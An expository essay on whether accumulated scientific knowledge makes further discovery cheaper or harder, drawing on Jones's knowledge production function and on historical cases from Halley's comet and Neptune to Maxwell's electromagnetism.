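# How accumulated scientific knowledge affects the cost of further discovery

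## What past knowledge does to the cost of a discovery

A researcher who starts work today inherits laws, mathematical methods, measurements and instruments that earlier researchers developed, and can use most of them with little effort beyond learning how. But other people have already made many of the easier discoveries. Economists who study growth call the inherited help the standing-on-shoulders effect, and the depletion of easy discoveries the fishing-out effect. People who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether a mature science makes its next discovery cheaper or more expensive, because "cheaper" has more than one meaning.

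The cost of a discovery is all the work and delay that one new result requires. Someone must learn what others already know, think of an idea worth trying, calculate what follows from it, and make measurements to test it. They must also wait, for example for engineers to finish an instrument or for patients in a drug trial to recover or relapse.

Past knowledge can lower one of these costs and raise another. A good theory reduces the thinking needed by narrowing the search for ideas, but a student may need years to master it (economists call the growing amount to learn the "burden of knowledge"). Once a theory agrees with observation to three decimal places, researchers need an instrument that reaches the fourth to find a fault in it. Suppose a result takes ten months, two each for learning, thinking, calculating, measuring and waiting. If better theory halves the thinking and calculating,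 but the questions still open need three times as much measuring, the next result takes twelve months.

### Reusable models

Most of the savings come from reuse. A reusable model is a law, equation, method or dataset made for one problem that others can apply to further problems with little extra work. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, applies to both planets and pendulums. A method for adding up very long sums works for any problem that contains such a sum. A mathematical template is a set of equations that fits systems with nothing physical in common. A dataset such as a star catalogue saves later astronomers from repeating the measurements. Instruments can also be reused, but a telescope can point in only one direction at a time.

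In *Growth and Ideas*, a survey of growth theory, Jones (2004) gives the economic reason why knowledge is so easy to reuse. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A firm that has designed a chip can make it in ten factories without designing it ten times. A trained scientist, by contrast, can't work on two projects at the same time. Sharing the law of motion therefore takes nothing away from those who already use it, but each new user still has to spend time and effort learning it.

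*Magnets, spins, and neurons* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2014) retraces a spring example from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who studied how mathematics is reused. The equation F = ma leaves the force F open. Hooke's law gives the force for springs as F = −kx, where x is how far the spring has stretched and k is its stiffness. Combining the two gives −kx = ma, which Humphreys calls a computational template. It is general, so someone can solve it once for all springs, and the only new work for a particular spring is to measure k. He thinks the quantitative sciences rest on a fairly small number of such templates and would be far harder if each phenomenon needed its own mathematics.

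### From magnets to memory

The Ising model is a well-documented case of a template that moved. Physicists built it in the 1920s to study iron, whose atoms behave like tiny magnets. Below about 770 °C they line up and the metal is magnetic; above that temperature heat scrambles them. The model reduces each atom to a "spin" S that is either +1 or −1, and gives each pair of neighbours a coupling J. The energy of the whole is

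E = −½ Σ J_ij S_i S_j

so that, when J is positive, energy falls if neighbours point the same way. The formula is short, but to find how the magnet behaves at a given temperature a physicist has to sum over every possible arrangement of the spins. There are 2^N arrangements of N spins, and a hundred spins already give about 10^30. Ernst Ising solved the case of a single line of atoms, found no sudden onset of magnetism, and wrongly concluded that there would be none in two or three dimensions either. Rudolf Peierls in 1936 and Lars Onsager in the 1940s showed otherwise.

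In the 1970s physicists adapted the model to spin glasses, materials in which some pairs of atomic spins tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. In David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick's version, every spin interacts with every other, and the system has many low-energy arrangements. In 1982 John Hopfield, a theoretical physicist, turned this into a model of memory. He replaced the spins with neurons that are either active or inactive, and the interactions between spins with connections that grow stronger when two neurons fire together. Each low-energy arrangement is a stored pattern, and a network that starts from part of a pattern moves to lower-energy arrangements until it reaches the whole pattern.

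Hopfield used an existing energy formula, and his rule for how the network changes state was one Roy Glauber had published for magnets in 1963. Applying these ideas to neurons was still difficult. B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley had suggested the analogy between neurons and interacting atoms in 1954, twenty-eight years before anyone made it work this well. Hopfield first tried a different borrowed model, John Conway's Game of Life, but could not find rules that behaved as he wanted. He also had to assume that each connection is equally strong in both directions, which is unrealistic for a brain.

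Humphreys explains the spread of templates largely by tractability: people reuse the equations they can solve. Knuuttila and Loettgers think this is not the whole explanation, because a concept moved with the equations, that many simple units acting on one another can produce order in the whole. Researchers carried the spin-glass model into neuroscience while physicists were still arguing over whether its main method of calculation produced artefacts, and Hopfield skipped the sum over arrangements. The Hopfield case supports their account and suggests that a template saves thinking at least as much as calculating. Knuuttila and Loettgers note in *Magnetized Memories* that the same model later found uses in computer science and the study of financial markets. Herfeld and Peruzzi (2026), in *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science*, observe that such transfers continue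 even as science becomes more specialised, which probably leaves fewer people who know two fields well enough to spot a match.

### The knowledge production function

Case studies of this kind show where savings come from. They give no way to weigh the savings against the easy findings already gone. For that, economists use an equation that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models implied that an economy with more research should grow faster, and the record of the industrial countries did not bear this out. Charles Jones changed the part of the model that produces knowledge:

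dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the amount that researchers add to it per unit of time.
- L is research effort, usually the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) governs what happens when more people work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. Below 1 they produce less than that, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The examples below set λ = 1.
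- φ (phi) governs how the existing stock of knowledge changes what a researcher can add.

Past discoveries raise each researcher's output when φ is positive and lower it when φ is negative. Jones compares the negative case to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. He says explicitly that φ is a net figure. If φ = 0, past work might have no effect on later research, or the science's tools might have become ten times better while its open problems became ten times harder. An estimate of φ alone would not separate the two cases.

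Discoveries get harder to find, and rising standards explain this better than a shortage of possibilities does. Twenty steps can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. Many of those orders may be useless, but someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have covered less than a fifth of them. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) builds on a model of invention as search, in which improvements become harder as the threshold for a new discovery rises. *How I Work and Other Random Points* (Jones 2023), a set of lecture slides, uses the comparison of weather records. After K days in an unchanging climate, the chance that the next day sets a new record is about 1 in K.

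New discoveries can also make further discoveries easier. Schwichtenberg, in *There is still plenty of low-hanging fruit in science*, argues that knowledge is fractal and that each discovery opens territory with easy findings of its own, as quantum mechanics did for quantum computing and quantum cryptography. He adds that students now do in hours calculations that took the first researchers weeks. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as he acknowledges, students know that a solution exists and roughly how to reach it, and the effort needed to repeat a result is a poor guide to the effort needed to find the next one. The argument that discoveries open new territory is harder to dismiss. It implies that φ need not be constant. Jones's slides also allow for this, sketching several futures for the curve: increasing returns, waves that follow general-purpose technologies, or running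 out of ideas.

### Absolute and proportional progress

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage rate at which knowledge grows:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · L · A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, presents both versions, notes that they are equivalent, and says he alternates between them in his own papers. β (beta) is the rate at which proportional improvements get harder as knowledge grows.

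Take φ = 0.5, and a field with 100 units of knowledge in which one researcher adds 10 units a year. That is growth of 10 per cent. Now let the stock double to 200. The researcher adds 14.1 units a year, 1.41 times as many as before, because 2^0.5 is 1.41. But 14.1 is only 7.1 per cent of 200, so proportional growth per researcher has dropped to 0.71 of its former rate. Discovery in this field has become easier and harder at once, and both statements are correct. For other values of φ a doubling of knowledge has these effects:

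| φ | β | Absolute output per researcher | Proportional growth per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| −2 | 3 | × 0.25 | × 0.125 |

Much of the dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find arises because some writers measure progress in proportional terms and others in absolute terms. DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, conceded that ideas are getting harder to find on the proportional measure and asked why that should be the benchmark. Economists can fairly reply that income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and that this steady percentage is what needs explaining. The reply carries less weight in physics, where nobody expects each discovery to add a fixed percentage to the list of known particles. The choice of measure does not always change the answer, because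 the estimates of β that Jones reports range from about 0.2 for computer chips to about 3 for the American economy, and at 3 even absolute gains are getting harder.

Even the sign of φ can depend on how A is measured. Suppose telescope makers, with the same staff, add the same number of centimetres to the diameter of the largest mirror every year. If A is the diameter, φ is 0. But the light a mirror gathers depends on its area, which grows with the square of the diameter. Each year therefore adds more square centimetres than the last, and if A is the area, φ is 0.5. Proportional growth slows on either measure, so a claim that β is above zero is more robust than a claim about the sign of φ, which means little unless we know what A measures.

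*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on the Progress Forum, argues that ideas get harder to find while people get better at finding them. If only the first were true, the post argues, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries in front of them. This is right, but the post counts larger total inputs as part of getting better, and those belong to research effort, L. Progress can speed up for thousands of years with φ below zero if the number of people looking for ideas grows fast enough.

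### What φ would mean for a new source of intelligence

If a new source of research effort, human or machine, permanently raises the total tenfold, new knowledge immediately arrives ten times faster, whatever the value of φ. How fast it arrives after that depends almost entirely on φ.

If φ is exactly 1, growth stays ten times faster permanently. If φ is below 1, Jones (1998) shows in *Growth* that extra research raises the long-run level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate. The boost fades as knowledge accumulates and disappears once the stock has grown by a factor of 10^(1/β): a hundredfold for φ = 0.5, tenfold for φ = 0, and only 2.15-fold for φ = −2. In a field that had been growing at 1 per cent a year, the return to 1 per cent would take 180, 90 and 30 years respectively. If φ is above 1, each discovery speeds up the next so strongly that the equation reaches infinity in a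 finite time, although it stops being realistic well before then.

Using machines for research creates a feedback loop, because discoveries make an economy richer and a richer economy can buy more machines to do research. In his 2023 slides, Jones supposes that machines perform a share α of research tasks and derives a long-run growth rate of n / (β − α), where n is population growth. With β = 0.5, automating a quarter of the tasks doubles long-run growth from 2n to 4n, and growth rises without limit as α approaches β. With β = 3, α cannot reach β because it cannot exceed 1, and complete automation raises growth only from n/3 to n/2. So when A stands for productivity, the sign of φ determines whether full automation of research could produce runaway growth. Jones also notes that the automation of recent decades, including computers and the web, has not offset the slowdown in growth.

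All of these results treat research effort as a single input. Jones's 2004 chapter leaves equipment out of the production of ideas for simplicity, and mentions an alternative in which laboratories are an input alongside people. The omission matters if a new intelligence can think but cannot speed up a telescope or a clinical trial. In the example of the twelve-month result, an intelligence that made learning, thinking and calculating instant would still need six months for measuring and two for waiting, so the next discovery would come one and a half times as fast.

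## Newtonian gravity, from predicted planets to unsolved orbits

In 1687 Isaac Newton published a law of gravitation that let astronomers replace part of their searching with calculation. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Astronomers who know the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies in the solar system at one moment can combine this with F = ma and work out where everything will go next. The law is the same for a moon, a planet or a comet, and only the numbers change. Working through the numbers could still take months.

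### The return of Halley's comet

In 1705 the English astronomer Edmond Halley proposed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single object. *Halley's Comet Over New Zealand In 1910* (2026) quotes his words: "I dare venture to foretell" that it would return in 1758. Halley had to recognise the comet by its path, because dates alone were not enough. History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley's Comet* points out that a comet visible to the naked eye appears about once a year, and that the gap between this one's visits varies from 74 to 79 years. Astronomers had measured its path well only on its last three visits. Halley could also use Newton's theory to explain the uneven gaps. The comet had passed close to Jupiter in the summer of 1681, and he judged that Jupiter's pull would delay its next return.

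The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut set out to calculate the delay with Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute. They had to work out the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on the comet along its whole orbit. *From the Dining Room to the Collège royal* (2021) reproduces Lalande's recollection that he and Lepaute calculated from morning to evening for more than six months, sometimes even at meals. In November 1758 Clairaut announced that the comet would take about 618 days longer than on its previous circuit and would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. The nineteenth-century historian of science Whewell gives the predicted date as 13 April. Messier reports in *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet* that Clairaut warned the small quantities he had neglected might shift the date by a month. The comet passed closest to the Sun on 13 March.

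Clairaut's one-month error was about 5 per cent of the comet's 618-day delay. This is a fairer measure than comparing the error with the full 76-year orbit, which gives about 0.1 per cent, because anyone could have guessed 75 or 76 years without calculating.

Clairaut's calculation did little to help anyone find the comet. Its place in the sky depends on when it arrives, and before his announcement astronomers could only guess at the date. The Dutch astronomer Dirk Klinkenberg had worked out fourteen tracks, one for almost every month in which the comet might come. Charles Messier searched from Paris for two years before he saw it through his telescope on 21 January 1759, and a German amateur had already seen it on Christmas Day 1758, only weeks after Clairaut published. The calculation was more useful as a test of Newton's law. Without the planets' pull, the comet would have returned at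 equal intervals, and in René Descartes's rival theory comets wandered from star to star and never returned.

### Uranus by survey, Neptune by calculation

William Herschel found Uranus in 1781 while surveying the stars, with no prediction to guide him. Other astronomers had already recorded it 17 times, each time mistaking it for a star. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) recounts that Pierre Lemonnier made 11 of those observations. The astronomers' telescopes were good enough to show the planet, but they had no reason to look again at one point of light among thousands.

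The old sightings turned out to be valuable because they covered much more of the planet's 84-year orbit than the new ones. By the early nineteenth century, astronomers could not fit both sets to one orbit, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. To explain the mismatch, they suggested bad observations, a collision with a comet, a medium that slowed the planet, a massive moon, a law of gravity that failed at great distances, and an unseen planet.

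In the summer of 1845 Urbain Le Verrier, a French specialist in planetary orbits, took up the problem. He recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn, reworked the old observations, and found that the remaining discrepancy was too large to be measurement error. He then ruled out the other causes one at a time. He would consider changing the law of gravity only as a last resort, and he never needed to, because a planet beyond Uranus could explain the motion.

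Le Verrier had to work out an unknown planet's orbit from its effect on Uranus, the reverse of the usual calculation. Krajnović lists seven unknowns: the new planet's mass, its period, the date on which it and Uranus lined up, and four numbers that describe the orbit Uranus would follow if nothing disturbed it. Nobody had ever seen Uranus undisturbed, so an error in those four numbers could hide the new planet's effect. In Krajnović's modern fit, Neptune's pull accounts for a shift of about 550 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and the misjudged orbit of Uranus for about 500. The two shifts nearly cancelled in the early 1800s, leaving astronomers only 50 to 100 arcseconds to work from.

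Le Verrier made the problem manageable by guessing the planet's distance from the Sun. The Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets, put the next one at about 38 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). He then adjusted the other quantities until the calculated positions of Uranus matched the observed ones as closely as possible, and refined the distance later. According to Laskar (2017), *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, the work took about a year and fills some 1,300 manuscript pages, all apparently in his own hand.

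On 18 September 1846 Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle found Neptune that night. He and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, first looked for an object with a visible disc, without success. D'Arrest then suggested using a new star chart of the region. Galle read out the positions of stars while d'Arrest checked them off. Just after midnight they came to a star that was missing from the chart, and by the next night it had moved.

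Laskar gives the error in the predicted position as 52 arcminutes, a little less than one degree. The area within one degree of the predicted place covers about one part in 13,000 of the sky, which is roughly how far the calculation narrowed the search. Observers still had to search carefully. James Challis in Cambridge had been looking since 29 July, and he recorded Neptune in August without noticing because he did not compare his observations from different nights carefully enough. He lacked the Berlin chart, but he had the neighbouring one, which covered Neptune's position that month. He also lacked consistent guidance from John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician who had worked on the same problem. Adams's predictions varied by about 20 degrees, and he published none of them before the discovery.

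### How much of it was luck

Le Verrier and Adams had the direction nearly right and much of the rest wrong.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Distance in 1846 (AU) | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Le Verrier had stated that Neptune's average distance from the Sun must lie between 35.04 and 37.90 AU, but the true value is well outside that range. Benjamin Peirce of Harvard called the discovery a "happy accident".

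Le Verrier replied that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only from 1812 to 1842, and that nobody could expect such evidence to give Neptune's position outside those years. He had overestimated Neptune's distance and mass, and the two errors partly offset each other, whereas nothing would have offset an error in direction. This is a good defence, since an observer needs the direction to find the planet. But he was lucky in his timing. Uranus overtakes Neptune only about once in 171 years, and it did so in 1822, when astronomers had been following Uranus for four decades. If the two planets had lined up a century earlier, he would have had much less evidence to work with.

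*The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) calls Neptune the only planet in the solar system that anyone has found from its effect on other orbits, and lists many failed attempts to find others. The American astronomer W. H. Pickering predicted seven planets between 1909 and 1932. Percival Lowell inferred a planet of about seven Earth masses from small discrepancies that remained in the orbit of Uranus. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto close to the expected place, after examining photographs containing millions of points of light. Pluto is about 3,200 times lighter than the planet Lowell had inferred, so the agreement in position was a coincidence. Tombaugh found Pluto by surveying the sky, as Herschel had found Uranus. The discrepancies disappeared when astronomers corrected Neptune's mass by half a per cent after the Voyager 2 spacecraft flew past it.

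This is a clear example of the fishing-out effect. Neptune was massive enough, and close enough to Uranus, to produce a signal well above measurement error. Once astronomers had accounted for it, the remaining signals were so small that a slightly wrong mass estimate could look like the effect of an unseen planet. Batygin and colleagues argue that the alignment of some distant icy bodies' orbits is evidence of a ninth planet, 400 to 800 AU from the Sun. Those bodies take thousands of years to orbit the Sun, and nobody had seen the planet when they wrote.

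### Vulcan

Le Verrier used the same method on Mercury. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slowly, mostly because the other planets pull on it. In 1859 he calculated that their pull should turn it by about 527 arcseconds a century. When he added another 38 arcseconds, his calculations almost perfectly fitted 21 observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun, made between 1697 and 1848. The modern value for this excess is 43 arcseconds a century, a rate at which the axis would take three million years to turn once around the Sun.

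Le Verrier considered making Venus a tenth heavier, which would have removed the excess precession of Mercury's orbit but spoiled the agreement with changes in the Earth's tilt. He therefore proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, or a swarm of smaller bodies. The proposed planet was soon named Vulcan, and a suitable orbit was easy to find with Newtonian mechanics. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a body of three Earth masses circling the Sun every three days would produce the right effect. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, inspected his instruments and believed him. Astronomers searched for decades but never confirmed the sighting. According to *The History of Astrometry* (2012), Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced that he had discovered a second planet. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general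 theory of relativity, a new law of gravity, accounted for the excess without a new planet.

Le Verrier had good reasons not to change Newton's law. In the 1740s Clairaut had calculated from the law that the Moon's orbit should take about 19 years to turn once, but the true figure is a little under nine. *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015) describes how Clairaut proposed an extra force to explain the difference, then later discovered that Newton's law gave the right motion without it. The Moon's anomaly came from a faulty calculation, Uranus's from an undiscovered planet, the one Lowell studied from a wrong mass for Neptune, and Mercury's from the law itself. Changing the law only as a last resort was therefore the right policy in three of the four cases.

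In the fourth case, reusing the model made discovery harder. This happens when the fault lies in the model itself, because its users will first spend a long time looking for an explanation that keeps it. The better the model's record, the longer they can reasonably keep looking. It is less certain how much time was lost on Vulcan. Nobody in 1859 had a better law, and Le Verrier's careful measurement of the excess was available when Einstein needed to test his theory.

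### Why exact solutions ran out

Newton's law also has a mathematical difficulty that better telescopes can't remove. For two bodies, the equations have an exact solution. One body moves around the other along the curve

r = p / (1 + e cos θ)

where r is the distance between them, θ is the angle, p sets the size of the orbit and e is its eccentricity. To find where the body is on a given date someone must solve one further equation numerically, but that takes only a few lines. With three bodies there is in general no such formula.

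Mathematicians look for exact solutions by finding quantities that never change, such as total energy, because each one reduces the number of unknowns. Describing the motion of three bodies at any moment takes eighteen numbers, three for each body's position and three for its velocity. The conservation of energy, momentum and angular momentum, together with the steady motion of the centre of mass, give ten relations. Around 1890 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that in general there are no others of the well-behaved kind that an exact solution would need.

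Astronomers had long worked around the problem with perturbation methods. They start with the exact ellipse a planet would follow around the Sun alone, then add a series of corrections for the pull of the other planets. This works well when the corrections shrink quickly, but sometimes they don't. Jupiter moves 30.35 degrees a year and Saturn 12.22, and one of the corrections has to be divided by 2 × 30.35 − 5 × 12.22, which is only −0.40. Dividing by such a small number makes a tiny effect large. Le Verrier met such small divisors in 1840 when he tried to establish whether the orbits of the four inner planets are stable. A slight change in the assumed mass of Mercury or Venus could make a divisor zero or reverse its sign. He appealed to mathematicians to find an exact solution, hoping that the trouble lay only in the form of the calculation. According to Laskar, Poincaré answered this appeal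 about fifty years later by showing that the trouble lay in the planetary problem itself.

Carrying the same calculation further did not always help. In 1840 Le Verrier put the slow turning of Jupiter's orbit at 22.43 arcseconds a year. He then worked out a difficult set of further terms, which changed the result by 0.32 arcseconds, and concluded that only better values for the planets' masses could improve it much. In 1897 the American astronomer George Hill included a different set of terms, which depend on the near-match between the periods of Jupiter and Saturn, and got 27.73. The modern value is 28.25.

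Small errors in the starting values can also grow until prediction fails. Astronomers followed Lexell's comet for four months in 1770 and have not seen it since. It later passed close to Jupiter. When Le Verrier studied the comet in the 1840s, he found a family of orbits that fitted the observations about equally well, including one on which it would have hit Jupiter. But he showed that he could describe them all with a single adjustable number, and astronomers still use this method for asteroids that pass close to planets.

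As predictions of Halley's comet improved, the main difficulty shifted from arithmetic to observation. Clairaut's prediction for 1759 was off by a month. For the return of 1835, the French astronomer Philippe de Pontécoulant reduced the error to within two days, still calculating by hand. Times Higher Education's *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?* reports that a computer program at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California came within five hours for 1986. Electronic computers had made the arithmetic far less laborious, but the error fell only about tenfold. By then the calculation had to include the push from gas escaping from the comet, which the program's author estimated from all the known earlier returns. More computing can make better use of those observations, but observations of another return must wait until 2061.

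### What mechanics left to other sciences

The methods outlasted many of the problems that prompted them. Perturbation theory works wherever a hard problem is close to one with an exact solution, and physicists later applied it to atoms.

Potential theory came from the study of gravity in the eighteenth century. Instead of three components of force at every point in space, it uses one number, the potential V, whose slope gives the force. In empty space V obeys

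∂²V/∂x² + ∂²V/∂y² + ∂²V/∂z² = 0

The equation contains no masses and no G. It also holds for electric charges at rest and for heat flowing steadily through a solid, so a solution found in one subject can be used in the others.

Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who had also worked out the long-term changes in the planets' orbits, rewrote mechanics in terms of energy. His method starts from L = T − V, where T is the energy of motion and V is now the stored energy, and obtains the equations of motion from

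d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) = ∂L/∂q

Here q can be any quantity that describes the system, and q̇ is its rate of change. For a pendulum of length l, Newton's approach uses two coordinates and the tension in the string. Lagrange's uses only the angle θ and gives θ̈ = −(g/l) sin θ in a couple of lines. Here θ̈ is the angle's acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. This saves only a little work for a pendulum, but the saving is very large for a machine with many joints.

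In the 1830s the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton recast mechanics again, in a form that it shares with optics. He replaced L with the total energy H, written in terms of positions q and momenta p:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

In *How Physics Will Change—and Change the World—in 100 Years*, the physicist Frank Wilczek calls this at first a pleasing exercise that contained no new physics. A count of new discoveries made in 1840 would have left it out. Fifty years later it was the foundation of statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the motion of very many particles, and a century later it was central to quantum theory. The Ising model's energy formula, which physicists call its Hamiltonian, also descends from it.

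## Electromagnetism and the route to relativity

Gravity, electric charge and steady heat flow share an equation, which William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, turned into a method of research. In 1841, aged 17, he sent a journal a paper that matched heat with electricity term by term: temperature with electrical potential, a source of heat with a charge, and the flow of heat with the electric force. For example, heat from a small source inside a large uniform solid spreads over a sphere of area 4πr² at a distance r, so the flow through each square centimetre falls as 1/r². Charles-Augustin Coulomb had already found by experiment that the force between electric charges falls in the same way.

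Thomson first used known results about electricity to solve problems about heat. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Thomson, Sir William (Baron Kelvin of Largs)* (2008), he began applying results about heat to electricity in 1845, when the French mathematician Joseph Liouville asked him to explain a disagreement. Coulomb's followers held that charges act on each other directly across a distance. The English experimenter Michael Faraday, who used almost no mathematics, claimed that electric influence spreads along curved lines through whatever lies between them. Heat from several sources also flows along curved lines, although each source alone would send it straight outwards. Thomson used this comparison to show that the two accounts lead to the same predictions. Physicists could now use their existing solutions for heat to calculate with Faraday's lines.

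In notes of 1854 that he included in his *Reprint of Papers on Electrostatics and Magnetism*, Thomson acknowledges that Michel Chasles and Carl Friedrich Gauss had published the underlying theorems before him, and that George Green had done so in 1828, "with rich applications" to electricity. Thomson had looked for Green's essay for several years before he found a copy early in 1845. Four people had therefore done much of the same work, and a theorem can save others that work only if they know it exists and can get hold of it.

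### Maxwell's fluid and idle wheels

James Clerk Maxwell adopted Thomson's method. He opened *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, which he read in Cambridge in 1855 and 1856, by calling the state of electrical science "peculiarly unfavourable to speculation", because some parts had a mathematical theory and others lacked even the data for one. Longair (2015), in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, explains how Maxwell began with an imaginary incompressible fluid whose velocity represents the magnetic field. As much fluid must leave any region as enters it, so magnetic lines of force never begin or end. Electric lines begin and end on charges, which act as sources and sinks.

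In 1861 and 1862 Maxwell added a mechanical model in which space is filled with spinning tubes of fluid that turn faster where the magnetic field is stronger. Neighbouring tubes that turn the same way would rub against each other, so he put small idle wheels between them, as an engineer might. The wheels represented electricity. They can roll along in a metal and form a current, but in an insulator or empty space they can only shift slightly and spring back.

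This springiness added a term to his equations. A changing electric field shifts the wheels, and Maxwell counted the shift as a current, which produces magnetism as any other current does. For an electric field E and a magnetic field B at right angles to each other, varying only along a line x in empty space, the equations in modern notation are

∂E/∂x = −∂B/∂t

∂B/∂x = −μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t

Here ε₀ and μ₀ are constants that fix the strength of electric and magnetic forces. The equation for ∂E/∂x expresses a discovery Faraday made in 1831, that a changing magnetic field produces an electric one. In the equation for ∂B/∂x, everything on the right comes from Maxwell's new current. Combining the two gives

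∂²E/∂x² = μ₀ε₀ ∂²E/∂t²

Mathematicians had known this equation since the 1740s, when they solved it for a vibrating string. It describes a wave with speed

c = 1/√(μ₀ε₀)

Maxwell could calculate this speed from a quantity that Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had already measured, the ratio between two systems of electrical units. The result was 310,740 kilometres a second, within about 1 per cent of Hippolyte Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light, and Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. The close agreement was partly luck. Léon Foucault soon obtained a better value for light, 298,000 kilometres a second, 4 per cent below the electrical figure.

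Faraday suggested that light might be a disturbance travelling along lines of force, but Maxwell later noted that in 1846, when Faraday proposed this, nobody had the data to calculate the disturbance's speed. It was fifteen years before anyone could test the idea, and the measurement that made a test possible came from people working on a different problem.

### The equations without the machine

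Maxwell never claimed that the wheels in his earlier mechanical model were real. In *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865), he dropped them and kept the equations, which numbered twenty, in twenty variables. Longair traces part of the new approach to Lagrange's mechanics, which can describe a machine without a full account of its hidden parts. Heinrich Hertz later wrote that Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations.

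Maxwell kept the ether, a substance that supposedly filled all space and carried light. He took it as "a datum derived from a branch of science independent" of electricity. This was reasonable, because every familiar wave travelled in some material and the wave theory of light had a very good record. The ether also made his model possible, since the model's wheels and tubes had to be parts of something.

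Maxwell's theory was hard to learn. Longair quotes Henri Poincaré, who said that French physicists felt discomfort and even mistrust when they first read Maxwell, and the physicist Freeman Dyson, who explained that the theory is simple only for people who have stopped looking for a mechanism behind the fields. Oliver Heaviside and Hertz later condensed Maxwell's twenty equations into roughly the form that students now learn, although Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* credits Maxwell with four short equations. Longair thinks this took only simple changes. They added no new physical law, but they made the existing laws much easier to learn.

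Hertz tested the theory in Karlsruhe in 1887 and 1888. He made sparks jump across a gap in a circuit, so that current surged back and forth millions of times a second, and he detected the waves by the tiny sparks they raised in a loop of wire some metres away. When he reflected the waves from a metal sheet, the outgoing and returning waves combined into a fixed pattern whose spacing gave the wavelength. He calculated the frequency from a formula Thomson had derived in 1853 for oscillating currents. Multiplying the wavelength by the frequency gave a speed of the same order as the speed of light. The apparatus was cheap, and physicists could have built something like it years earlier, but they would hardly have known what to look for without the theory. In 1901 Guglielmo Marconi reported receiving a radio signal across the Atlantic.

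### The sixth decimal place

By the 1890s some physicists believed they had most of the basic laws. In 1894, at the opening of a laboratory in Chicago, the American physicist Albert Michelson said that the great underlying principles were probably already firmly established. He expected further discoveries but thought they would need very precise measurement, and he quoted an unnamed eminent physicist who expected future truths to lie "in the sixth place of decimals". An article on Project Syndicate gives the popular, less careful version, in which "eminent voices" declared physics at an end in 1890.

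Kelvin was more careful still. In a lecture of April 1900 he described two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. The first, which he called "very dense", was that the Earth seemed to move through the ether without any detectable effect. The second was that a rule for how energy divides among the motions of molecules gave wrong values for the heat that gases absorb. Relativity grew out of the first problem, and the second was part of a wider failure that led to quantum theory.

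Michelson was right that easy findings were scarce within the existing framework, because physicists had already worked through most of the problems they could solve on paper and check with ordinary apparatus. He was also right that small discrepancies would matter. When he tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, he was looking for an effect of one part in a hundred million.

But he assumed that small discrepancies would not overturn the principles, and he had no way to judge how much lay outside the framework. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 with a type of glass tube that many laboratories already owned. Henri Becquerel found radioactivity in 1896, and J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897. None of these discoveries required measurements to the sixth decimal place. Researchers can see when they are running out of problems that their theory allows them to pose,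 and the fishing-out effect is then real, but this is poor evidence about problems they can't yet pose.

### Two successful theories in conflict

In Newtonian mechanics, speeds add, so someone walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 moves at 105 relative to the track. Maxwell's equations contain one fixed speed for light, c, with no term for the observer's motion. Physicists took c to be the speed relative to the ether. On that view, the Earth's motion around the Sun, at about 30 kilometres a second, should produce an ether wind that alters the measured speed of light.

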